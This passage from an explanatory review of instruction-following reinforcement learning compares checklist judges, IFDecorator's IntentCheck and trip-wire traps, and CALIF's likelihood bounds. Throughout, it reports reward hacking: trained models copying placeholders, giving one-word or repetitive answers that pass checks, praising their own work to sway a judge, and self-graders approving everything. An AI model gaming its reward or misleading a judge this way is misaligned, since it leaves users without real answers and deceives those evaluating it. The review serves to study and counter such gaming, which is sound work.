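To weigh the two effects, the Cohere team compares each reward's policy update with the update that the true target would give, using the mean squared error. For a correct answer, the checklist does at least as well if *p′* ≥ *p*. For an incorrect one, it does at least as well if

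$$\big(1-q'+(p'+q'-1)\Delta\big)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\;1-q$$

The left side is the squared bias plus the limit on the variance, and the right side is the error of the single verdict. A longer list shrinks only the limit on the variance. If the squared bias alone is larger than 1 − *q*, the checklist does worse than the single verdict at any length.

The team measured these probabilities for two judges. For the smaller one, GPT-OSS-20B, *q* was 0.662, *p′* was 0.873 and *q′* was 0.717, so the right side is 0.34. On a four-item list, the left side is 0.25 for an incorrect answer that passes one item, 0.40 for one that passes two and 0.59 for one that passes three. The guarantee therefore covers only the answer that passes one item. For the tribute, which passes three, the squared bias alone is 0.53, so the single verdict gives the more accurate update.

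The researchers report that the bias is small enough in 81.5% of the answers they sampled. But an incorrect answer passes their test only if Δ is below about 0.09 with the smaller judge and 0.01 with the larger one. So almost all of the 81.5% must be answers that were fully correct or met no constraint. Most of the remaining answers are partly correct, the kind that partial credit is meant for.

Even so, partial credit can train a model well. GRPO compares answers within a group, so rewarding a near miss does little harm when a complete answer scores higher. The risk is greatest when no answer in the group is complete, as with the three drafts. The algorithm in *Soft-SVeRL* reduces the bias by giving complete answers the full reward and giving other answers the share of checks they passed multiplied by a factor β.

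Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because the same judge reads the same answer for every item, so one misleading line can cause several errors. For example, when RIFL's policy added praise of its own work, that praise could affect the verdict on any criterion. With four items and a correlation of 0.5 between errors, averaging leaves 62.5% of the variance of a single item's error, compared with 25% if the errors are independent. The team acknowledges that correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging.

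### The test on 56,339 prompts

To test the theory, the same team trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 56,339 prompts with constraints drawn from IFEval's 25 types. Programs can check all of these constraints exactly, so the researchers could compare each learned reward with the true result. In the main runs, the reward came only from a judge. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, most of which had five to eight items. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 500 steps, using eight answers per prompt.

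| Source of the reward | IFEval |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, single verdict | 80.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 84.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, single verdict | 85.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 85.00 |
| Exact programs | 88.92 |

Checklists scored 3.4 points higher than a single verdict with the smaller judge and 0.6 points lower with the larger one. This fits the prediction that splitting the judgement helps most when single verdicts are noisy. The 0.6-point gap is too small to favour either method, especially as the team reports the best run from several learning rates. With the larger judge, the checklist still did better on MATH500, a mathematics test, scoring 90.2% against 88.0%, although the training data contained no mathematics.

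When giving a single verdict on each answer, the smaller judge accepted only 47.7% of the answers that the programs passed. When judging item by item, it was right about 87.3% of the constraints that answers had met. But a judge that reads the whole prompt also considers whether the answer does the task. In the researchers' example, a prompt asks for two science fiction books, with "Happy Reading!" at the end. A judge might reject a list containing *1984* because it classifies the novel as political fiction, while the programs check only that there are two entries and the right ending.

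In this experiment, such a rejection counts as the judge's error even if the user would agree with it. The programs determine whether the judge is correct and IFEval determines the final score, and neither measures how well an answer addresses the request. The results therefore show that checklists are better at teaching a model to meet constraints when the judge is weak, but not which reward produces answers that users prefer.

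The "S" in the name stands for self-verification, in which the model being trained grades its own answers and the same training updates its grading. Without safeguards, the model learned to answer yes to nearly every question, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% within 400 steps. With labelled examples, recent answers, repeated votes and a penalty on lenient verdicts added, the score was 77.0% after 100 steps, still well below the result with an outside judge.

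### Weights taken from the answers

The weights considered so far depend only on the prompt. Discriminative variance weighting (DIVA) also uses the answers. Cook and colleagues designed it to favour items that distinguish good answers from bad ones within the current group, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the reward. They used this weighting to achieve their 11.8% gain on AlpacaEval. They also had models revise answers using the models' own checklist verdicts, which worked better than open-ended self-correction.

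An item that every draft passes, or every draft fails, adds the same amount to every score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the item has no effect on training. Since GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the item doesn't weaken the effect of the others either. The weighting therefore matters more for items on which nearly all drafts get the same result, where a single failure may be only a judge's mistake.

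An item's variance doesn't measure its importance, though. Each item fails in exactly one of the three drafts, so weighting by variance alone would count all four items equally, and the tribute would still tie with the curt draft. In a group of eight emails where one lacks the invitation and four are cold, the variance is 0.11 for the invitation and 0.25 for the tone, so tone would count more than twice as much as the invitation.

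*MatrixReward* (2026) also gives more weight to criteria with varied results, but lowers the weight of criteria whose results rise and fall together. In the three drafts, the word limit and the repeated time have identical results, so each would count for less. It then combines these weights with preset ones, which could restore the invitation's importance.

Items on which every answer gets the same result can still be useful if the reward isn't a sum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The paper uses it to infer a quality score for each answer from all its results together, so even a unanimous item can change the distance between two answers' scores.

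Some criteria can also affect the reward more than others, even with equal weights, when the judge reports its confidence instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the average score of answers that satisfy it and the average score of those that don't. A criterion with a large gain dominates the sum. For example, if the judge is confident about length but less confident about warmth, length would count for more than warmth without anyone intending it.

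They expected equalising the gains to help, but it made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, raw confidence scores put 75.3% of groups in exactly the right order, compared with 70.3% after the correction. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Counting yes/no verdicts ranked only 31.4% of groups correctly, largely because it produced so many ties. Their own solution keeps the confidence scores but limits how far any criterion can separate two answers. In this test, the right order ranks answers by how many criteria they truly satisfy, so the tribute would still count as better than the long draft.

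### Alternating between groups of criteria

Averaging shrinks the differences between answers as well as the noise. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, prove this for rewards that combine several groups of criteria. Suppose each group's reward has variance σ², group *m* has a share $\beta_m$ of the total weight, and no two groups have a correlation above ρ, which is less than 1. The variance of the combined reward *R* then satisfies

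$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\le\sigma^2\Big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_m\beta_m^2\Big)<\sigma^2$$

With five groups of equal weight and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 60% of σ². In a test on 16 answers to each of 5,000 medical prompts, the combined reward had an average variance of 0.10, while the variances of the separate groups ranged from 0.16 for communication quality to 0.20 for instruction following.

Their method therefore trains on one group at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, rather than adding the groups together, and moves to another after each pass through the data. Across four sizes of Qwen3 model, this raised scores on held-out medical prompts by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model went from 0.762 to 0.788.

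The order of the groups also mattered. With the 4B model, fixed orders chosen at random averaged 0.712. Trying each group on 30% of the data before choosing the next one raised the score to 0.746 but took about a third longer. This search ended up using every group equally often, so the improvement came from the order alone.

But the shrinking variance may not explain these gains. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so halving every difference between rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Averaging hurts only if it shrinks the real differences more than the noise, which may happen when a judge makes the same kind of error on every item. Consistent with the analysis in *Soft-SVeRL*, averaging helps if good answers tend to pass many items together and the judge's errors are independent.

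Alternating between groups doesn't determine which one matters most either. Suppose training on Maya's email alternated between the request, the two verifiable constraints and the tone. In the first stage, the tribute would get an advantage of −1.4, and nothing in that stage could make up for the missing invitation. But it would get +0.7 in each of the other two stages, so the advantages would sum to zero if the drafts stayed the same.

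### An item that is not on the list

The draft with Maya's invented move to a competitor passes all four items, so it scores 1 whether the reward is all-or-nothing, averaged or weighted in any way. An honest draft that passes all four gets the same score, because these formulas use only the verdicts. A judge that reads the whole answer and gives an overall score might detect the invention, but only by considering more than the list.

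The Cohere experiment gives some idea of how much a poor checklist reduces the benefit of training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and the same averaging, checklists written by the untrained policy led to an IFEval score of 75.1% after 200 steps, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 85.9% for lists of the true constraints. The faults the researchers found in generated lists included missing constraints, irrelevant items, and items that combined several requirements.

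The medical study had the same limitation. Its criteria didn't forbid recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, so adding such a recommendation to an answer barely changed the summed reward. The same edit lowered the reward by only 1.4 points when the criteria were grouped, and by 5.8 points when each group also had a failure clause. A failure clause is a sentence describing something that would void the whole group.

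## Trap instructions and a separate check of intent

A failure clause can void a group of criteria, but somebody has to write one for every group. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks once whether the whole answer serves the instruction's purpose. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A script can check this by searching for text between the brackets. The model returns `<<title>>`, which matches the search pattern and earns the full reward even though the user still has no title.

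The appendix reprints answers of this kind from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained without the question about intent. One prompt quotes a review of a restaurant that has closed permanently and asks whether the review is positive or negative. The answer must be in capitals, have at least two italic passages and use the letter "y" fewer than three times. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY", which meets all three constraints but doesn't answer the question. Another prompt gives a passage about sport in Plymouth and asks which basketball team is based there. The answer must include at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as "[author]". The passage names the Plymouth Raiders, but the model wrote two sentences full of placeholders and left the team out.

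In both cases the filler comes from the prompt's description of the format. Copying it is about the easiest way to pass, because the example in the prompt already has the form the script accepts.

### Selecting prompts by pass rate

The method, IFDecorator, begins with the prompts. Guo and colleagues took about 21,000 instructions from public datasets and had a model split each one into a task, its constraints and any input text. A loop then makes the instructions harder. In one role, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct adds constraints to an instruction *x* and updates the checks to match. In another, it writes eight answers, and the loop computes the share that pass the combined check *V*:

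$$P(x)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}V(x,y_j)$$

The loop keeps an instruction if this pass rate is above 0 and at most 0.5, which means one to four of the eight answers pass. If more pass, the instruction is too easy and gets further constraints. If none pass, the instruction is too hard or contradicts itself, and the model makes a new version. The loop has five rounds, and round *n* applies the rewriting prompt *n* times and adds up to 3*n* random constraints of IFEval's types.

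This range suits GRPO, which needs groups with mixed results. Training used groups of five answers. If the policy passes an instruction half the time, a group has a 94% chance of mixed results. If it passes one time in eight, the chance is 49%. Estimating difficulty by counting constraints would take less compute, but Guo and colleagues found many hard instructions with few constraints and many easy ones with several.

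After five rounds, 7,324 instructions were in the range and 10,772 still had no passing answer. The team discarded those with no passing answer, then removed mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks because it had no reference answers for grading them. That left 3,625 instructions for training and 200 for validation.

A pass rate above zero shows that a model can meet the constraints, but not that it can complete the task sensibly while meeting them. The team had a model screen the rewritten instructions for coherence, but some odd ones remained. One requires a comparison table of how different ligands affect lanthanide complexes, exactly four paragraphs separated by asterisks, and fewer than three uses of the word "tooth".

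### IntentCheck as a veto

During training, scripts check the hard constraints. For soft constraints, a judge works through a short checklist on one constraint at a time and ignores the rest of the instruction. The combined check passes only if every script *s* and every judged criterion *c* passes:

$$V_H(x,y)=\bigwedge_{s\,\in\,\text{scripts}} s(x,y)\;\wedge\bigwedge_{c\,\in\,\text{criteria}} c(x,y)$$

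The symbol ∧ means "and". IntentCheck, written $V_T$, is a separate call to the judge, and the answer earns a reward only if this verdict is also a yes:

$$R(x,y)=V_T(x,y)\wedge V_H(x,y)$$

The judge is prompted to check whether the answer meets the instruction's main objectives, is coherent and free of unwarranted assumptions, suits the type of instruction (a question needs a complete answer, for example), and is safe. If the answer fails any check, the verdict is no, and partial fulfilment counts as failure. The template's slot for the instruction is named "instruction_wo_strict", so the judge apparently sees the instruction without its hard constraints. This focuses the judge on the task, but the judge may mark an answer down for following a strange format, as with GPT-4.1's ratings of the IF-RLVR model.

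The tribute to Maya passes both scripts and the tone check, but IntentCheck should reject it for leaving out the lunch, so its reward is 0. The judge might also reject the draft with the invented move to a competitor for its unwarranted assumption, though no item on the list covers it.

IntentCheck can only take a reward away, whereas the preference reward model in IF-RLVR's mixed reward can add a point that makes up for a missed constraint. If the judge approves everything, rewards are the same as without IntentCheck. Wrongly rejecting a good answer does more harm, because that answer then gets no more reward than a string of placeholders.

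### Traps kept out of the reward

To measure how often a model takes shortcuts, Guo and colleagues wrote a separate set of trap instructions, which they call trip wires. Each one invites a particular shortcut, as the blog title does, and comes with rules that recognise it. The project's web page, *Instruction Following Decorator*, compares them to sting operations. The rules look for four patterns:

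- placeholders copied from the prompt, such as `<<title>>` or "[name]"
- list entries with no real content
- trivial repetition, such as "p p p" to reach a required letter count
- section markers copied without proper sections

Let *T* be the set of traps, $D_x$ the patterns defined for trap *x*, and $y_x$ the policy's answer to it. The hack rate is the share of traps where at least one pattern matches:

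$$\text{hack rate}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}\Big[\bigvee_{d\in D_x} d(x,y_x)\Big]$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", and **1** is 1 if there is a match and 0 otherwise, so an answer with three kinds of shortcut counts once.

The traps do not affect the reward. Guo and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If matching a listed pattern lowered the reward, the policy could learn to avoid those patterns without writing better answers. For example, it might return `<<blog title>>`, which would lower the hack rate without helping the user.

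### Hack rates before and after training

Guo and colleagues plot each model's IFEval score against its resistance to the traps. Subtracting that resistance from 100% gives the hack rates below.

| Model | Training | IFEval | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method without IntentCheck | 90.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 83.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 79.5 | 14.5 |
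| Qwen2.5-32B | Full method | 87.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 73.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full method | 80.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 83.2 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full method | 85.4 | 17.2 |

The paper's introduction attributes a drop in hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60% to IntentCheck. But those figures compare the 32B model before training and after the full method, so the new prompts and the other checks may also have contributed. A cleaner comparison on the 7B model removes only IntentCheck from the full method. The hack rate was 27.6% without IntentCheck and 5.5% with it.

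The 7B model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than the 32B model trained with the full method. Adding IntentCheck lowered the 7B score to 83.73%, a difference of about 34 prompts. Guo and colleagues criticise earlier remedies for trading instruction following against general quality, but their own method also gives up some instruction following as IFEval measures it. Some of the 34 answers may have passed IFEval's programs without doing the task. The hack rate can't show how many, because it is measured on the trap prompts, not on IFEval's.

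The rate of 27.6% is also only two points above the untrained model's, and that model can't have learned its shortcuts from this reward. It may have learned them in earlier training or just made mistakes. Some patterns may also match acceptable answers, since a user who wants a letter template may well want "[name]" in it.

Tracking the hack rate through training gives better evidence that the reward teaches the habit. When scripts were the only source of reward, the rate rose from 25.58% at the start to a peak of 65.74%. Adding the judged criteria for soft constraints lowered it only slightly, because each criterion covers a single constraint and an answer can pass them without doing the task.

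### Effects on other abilities

Across 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the 7B model's average went from 66.95 to 67.18 and the 32B model's from 75.32 to 75.28. Most of these tests have fixed correct answers, so they would barely detect a decline in writing. WildBench uses real users' requests and is closer to testing what IF-RLVR damaged. The 7B model's WildBench score rose from 18.3 to 30.7 and the 32B model's from 25.7 to 35.3. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct graded those answers and also supplied the judged part of the reward, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce what that model scores highly.

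On FollowBench, the average share of instructions with every constraint met rose by about four points for both models. The 7B model improved on format, style and situation, but on content it fell from 72 of 125 instructions satisfied before training to 61 after. RLCF had raised the same starting model's content score. Checking whether an answer achieves the instruction's purpose should help more with content than with format, so the 7B result is some evidence against the check's effectiveness, although the 32B model improved slightly on content.

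### Which parts mattered

| Version of the 7B run | IFEval | Average of 12 general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.73 | 67.18 |
| Instructions that were too hard left in | 79.11 | 66.51 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning left in | 79.30 | 62.40 |
| One question in place of a checklist | 79.48 | 64.03 |
| KL penalty of 0.005 added | 82.62 | 65.88 |
| 7B judge in place of the 32B judge | 81.89 | 64.70 |

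Replacing the checklist for judged criteria with a single question lowered the score by 4.25 points on IFEval and 3.15 on the general tests. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the checklist's more accurate verdicts, which fits Cohere's finding that splitting the judgement helps when the judge is weak.

Prompt selection mattered about as much for IFEval. Keeping the instructions that no answer had passed lowered the score by 4.62 points, presumably because most of their groups contained only failures. Keeping mathematics and code prompts harmed general ability the most, because the judge then rewarded answers it could not reliably check.

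The 7B judge, which is the same model as the policy before training, still reduced the hack rate substantially, and the 32B judge reduced it only slightly more. But the policy trained with the 7B judge scored more than two points lower on the general tests than it had before training. Copied placeholders are easy to spot, so a weak judge can eliminate them and still miss subtler faults.

Without IntentCheck, the hack rate stayed high even with a KL penalty, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the penalty can't effectively prevent reward hacking. However, they tried only one coefficient, 0.005, which is lower than any mentioned above for Tülu 3. Although the training setups differ, a stronger penalty might have worked better.

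The team also tested whether training on answers collected beforehand would avoid the problem. None of the methods improved on the starting IFEval score of 72.64%, although the model wrote 64 answers to each instruction. DPO scored 71.53% and fine-tuning on the model's own passing answers scored 72.09%. Eight rounds of DPO with fresh answers left the score at 72.64%.

Guo and colleagues blame a shortage of usable prompts. For about 60% of the instructions, none of the 7B model's 64 answers passed, and DPO could form pairs from only 20%, or roughly 730 instructions. RLCF had kept about 52,000 pairs, so DPO's failure here may be due more to the small, hard dataset than to the method. But the shortage isn't the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on passing answers from Qwen2.5-72B used 68% of the instructions and the score still fell to 62.66%. The team suspects that the larger model's answers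 were too unlike the smaller model's.

### Shortcuts that neither part would catch

The researchers built the traps from shortcuts they had already observed, which exploit scripts. Once IntentCheck is part of the reward, a policy gains more from answers that mislead the judge. RIFL's policy misled its judge by praising its own work, and none of the four patterns would match a line assuring the reader that the email is complete. A falling hack rate could therefore mean that the model has stopped taking shortcuts or that it has moved to ones without a rule. People or an unrelated judge would have to read a sample of the answers to find out which. Guo and colleagues suggest generating traps automatically, which would save work, but each new trap would still need a rule that recognises the shortcut.

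IntentCheck uses a single yes-or-no question to judge whether a response serves the purpose of the request. IFDecorator splits soft constraints into specific questions because a single question did worse in the checklist experiment, but it doesn't do the same for intent. Wen and colleagues found that general-purpose judges rank answers less accurately when they compare them as a whole than when they check each constraint. Judging whole answers halved QwQ-32B's ranking score and cut Qwen2.5-72B's by almost three-quarters, to 0.048. Wen and colleagues didn't test the 32B model that IFDecorator uses, though Qwen2.5-72B belongs to the same family and is more than twice the size. Their labels also concern constraints, not the purpose of the request.

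A more capable judge would reduce these errors but require more computing resources. IFDecorator already sets aside eight GPUs for its judges, as many as it uses to train the 7B policy. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* looks for a signal that needs no extra model, partly because such checks require additional memory and computation.

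## Leading models that meet the constraint and neglect the request

The placeholder answers in the IFDecorator paper came from a small model that Guo and colleagues had trained. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues looked for the same habit in leading models that companies have released. They ran the models on IFBench, which has 58 unfamiliar types of constraint, and measured constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction is the benchmark's own loose score, the share of prompts where the answer passes every check. Response quality is the average of ratings by three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), who scored from 1 to 10 how well the answer serves the request, ignoring the constraint.

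Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. To test whether these models were worse at answering in general, the researchers also gave the models the requests without constraints. Every model in this comparison got high ratings on the requests alone. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and the largest drops were among the models with the highest constraint satisfaction.

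In an extreme case, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, wrote a full explanation when given only the request, and the judges rated it 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00. IFBench counts the second answer as a complete success. The model could have met the constraint and kept its explanation by working five numbers into it.

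Pyatkin and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2025, when they compared constraint checks with a judge's ratings for four existing models. The two measures agreed best for Tülu 3 70B and conflicted most for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which tended to prioritize the constraint over the request.

### What the IFBench leaderboard reports

When IFBench came out in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis runs 294 of IFBench's prompts five times each and reports the share of answers that pass under loose scoring. The leaderboard also lists each model's cost, speed and token use, but has no measure of whether the answers serve the request.

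IFBench scores differ widely between companies. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1%, GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and the leading Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was nevertheless near the top of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. A model could score 55% because it miscounts or because it favours the request when the request and the constraint conflict, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

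According to the same post, IFBench had not saturated, meaning that its scores still separated the best models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index because it had saturated, but still tests new models on it.

### OLMo 3 before and after RLVR

Leading models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to reveal the cause. Ai2 released checkpoints of its open OLMo 3 models from before and after the RLVR stage, which allows a closer comparison. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs. In all three, the checkpoint after RLVR met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers than the DPO checkpoint it started from.

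Each pair compares models from the same family, but the RLVR stage trained on other tasks alongside constraints, so rewards for those tasks could have caused some of the decline.

### The same training on five models

To isolate the constraint reward, the researchers ran IF-RLVR themselves. They used Pyatkin and colleagues' 95,373 training prompts, each with one to five constraints, and rewarded each response for the share of constraints it met. They trained Tülu 3 8B DPO and the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each Qwen3 model once with reasoning before the answer and once without, for a total of five configurations.

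On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every configuration. Constraint satisfaction rose most on word-choice constraints, which had been hardest for the untrained models. Quality also fell most on these constraints, and answers became much shorter.

Quality fell even on prompts that a model passed both before and after training, by an average of 1.26 points. In one of these prompts, the task was to explain what a short Python function does without using any word more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B explained the function in three sentences, which passed the check and got a 7 for quality. After IF-RLVR, its whole answer was "config", which also passed but got a 1 for quality.

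*LIFT*, from AI21 Labs, reports similar results from a separate test. Training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain constraints raised its IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0% but slightly lowered its scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, whose criteria also cover content. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, and to 18 by step 390. By then, some answers were just empty section headings or a single repeated phrase.

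One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave all the quality ratings in the five-model experiment, and no person rated the answers. Yoon and colleagues took the judge's instructions from Pyatkin and colleagues. The instructions mention depth and creativity, so they may favour longer answers. This could exaggerate the decline, though it would hardly explain the rating for "config".

### The term missing from the reward

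Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what goes wrong. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraint and *y* the answer. A good policy should favour answers that are probable given both the request and the constraint:

$$P(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;P(c\mid x,y)\cdot P(y\mid x)$$

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor left out is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

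$$\log P(c\mid x,y)+\log P(y\mid x)$$

The first term depends on whether the answer meets the constraint, which a program can check. The second is the likelihood of the answer given the request alone, and nothing in IF-RLVR's reward corresponds to it. So "Config" isn't penalized for being a very unlikely reply to a request to explain a function.

To estimate the second term, the researchers use a frozen copy of the model from before training. They show it the request without the constraint and average the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens of the answer:

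$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, this average fell from −1.50 before training to −5.91 after IF-RLVR. The probability of a typical token in its answers fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. The average also fell in the three OLMo 3 pairs.

Bayes' rule strictly requires summing the log-probabilities over all tokens rather than averaging them, but a sum would favour short answers. A one-token answer with a log-probability of −10 would beat a 100-token explanation averaging −1.5 per token, which totals −150. Averaging removes this bias but rewards repetition. Once an answer has repeated a phrase a few times, further repeats become easy to predict, and each one raises the average.

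Directly rewarding the average led to this problem. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B, any answer that met at least one constraint also earned a bonus that grew with its likelihood. Answers became more than three times as long, and most pairs of adjacent words in them were repeats. Quality fell to 1.91, lower than with plain IF-RLVR.

### CALIF's three regions

The researchers' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), only requires the likelihood to fall within a range. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. Both answers are scored for likelihood given the request alone. The constrained answer's score sets the lower bound $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained answer's score sets the upper bound $\ell_1$.

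Let $r_{\text{ver}}$ be the share of constraints that an answer meets, and ℓ its average log-likelihood. When $\ell_0\le\ell_1$, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}}>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1 \text{, or if } r_{\text{ver}}=0\end{cases}$$

The bonus α is 0.1. An answer below the range gets no bonus because it is a less natural reply to the request than what the model wrote before training. An answer above the range gets no reward because it is more predictable than the model's ordinary reply, which may be a sign of repetition. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, answers up to $\ell_1$ keep their plain constraint reward, and the rest get zero.

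Take the request to invite colleagues to Maya's lunch, with the two constraints that a program can check. Suppose $\ell_0$ is −1.6 and $\ell_1$ is −0.9, and the policy writes these three answers:

| Answer | Constraints met | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12:30 12:30" | 2 of 2 | −5.2 | 1.0 |
| A 70-word invitation that gives the time twice | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| An email that gives the time twice, then repeats "We hope to see you there" up to 78 words | 2 of 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

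IF-RLVR would give all three answers a reward of 1, so the group would give GRPO no training signal. Under CALIF, their advantages are about +0.6, +0.8 and −1.4. The real invitation has the highest advantage, but the useless string also becomes more probable because the repetitive email lowers the average reward. In a group with only the useless string and the real invitation, the advantages would be −1 and +1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.1 is enough to separate answers that pass the same number of checks.

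The bonus can't make up for a missed constraint, though. A warm invitation that gives the time only once would get at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, below the 1.0 for "12:30 12:30". Training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, twice the bonus.

Likelihood is also weak evidence of truth. If the invitation adds that Maya is leaving for a competitor, and that sentence is about as predictable as the rest of the email, the answer stays within the range and still gets 1.1.

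### Results and the two bounds

Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged at 4.59. This gain of 7.66 points (about 23 more IFBench prompts passed) is less than half of IF-RLVR's 17.95 points (about 54 more prompts). The IF-RLVR models would therefore rank higher on average on a leaderboard that counts only constraints. But GPT-5.6 Sol preferred CALIF's answers to IF-RLVR's in 78.1% of side-by-side comparisons, counting ties as half.

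The experiments on Qwen3-1.7B show what each part of the reward does.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
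| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, bare strings also get the bonus, and the results are close to those of plain IF-RLVR. Without the upper bound, answers grow longer and more predictable, though far less than with the direct bonus. Each bound is normally set from a single sampled answer, which could make it unreliable, but the results hardly changed when the researchers used eight samples to set slightly narrower or wider ranges.

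Yoon and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would have the same effect. They tried seven coefficients from 0 to 0.05, while Guo and colleagues had tried only one. The largest kept quality at 3.98, the same as before training, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, a gain of about two prompts. A strong penalty therefore prevents the damage but also most of the learning, because it keeps the policy close to its old answers to the full prompt, which includes the constraints, and so limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

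CALIF kept its gains at six bonus sizes from 0.001 to 1, and also without the KL penalty.

### Broader benchmarks and other remedies

IFBench resembles the training prompts, so the researchers also tested the models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, whose criteria cover content as well as form. Across nine scores for each of the five configurations, CALIF did better than the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR did better in 14. Six of those 14 came from one configuration, Qwen3-4B with reasoning, so the damage from constraint training varies a good deal between models.

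Three of CALIF's five shortfalls were on ComplexBench's "utility" score, which covers usefulness and factual accuracy. All three were smaller than one point. Averaged over the five configurations, utility barely changed with CALIF and fell by more than six points with IF-RLVR. CALIF thus seems to keep answers about as useful as before. Its gains are on the other criteria, such as meaning and word choice.

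IntentCheck and the reward model from Pyatkin and colleagues address the same problem by having a second model read each answer. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained two of the models with the same bonus of 0.1 for any answer that a judge rated above that judge's average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, quality was somewhat higher than with CALIF, but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. The quality scores were 5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu 3 and 5.32 against 4.95 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. The researchers attribute the higher quality partly to the judge having the same instructions in training and in the final test.

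CALIF's clearest advantage is that it needs only one extra pass of the reference model over each answer, with no judge or written description of quality.

*LIFT* takes a third approach by adding content requirements to the prompts themselves. Each training task asks for a document on a topic, and a judge checks, for example, whether the section on a championship's history covers its first tournament. Content requirements make up most of the reward, so a model gets almost no reward for formatting alone. Qwen2.5-7B's answers did not get shorter under this training, and its AdvancedIF score rose slightly, but its IFBench score rose by less than a point, compared with 16 points from training on IFTrain.

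### Does the constraint itself lower quality?

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models provide the recipe but break the rule, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to follow the rule and neglect the recipe. Any answer that obeys the rule will get a low rating as a recipe. The drop in response quality then results from doing what the prompt said, and it would be unfair to call it reward hacking.

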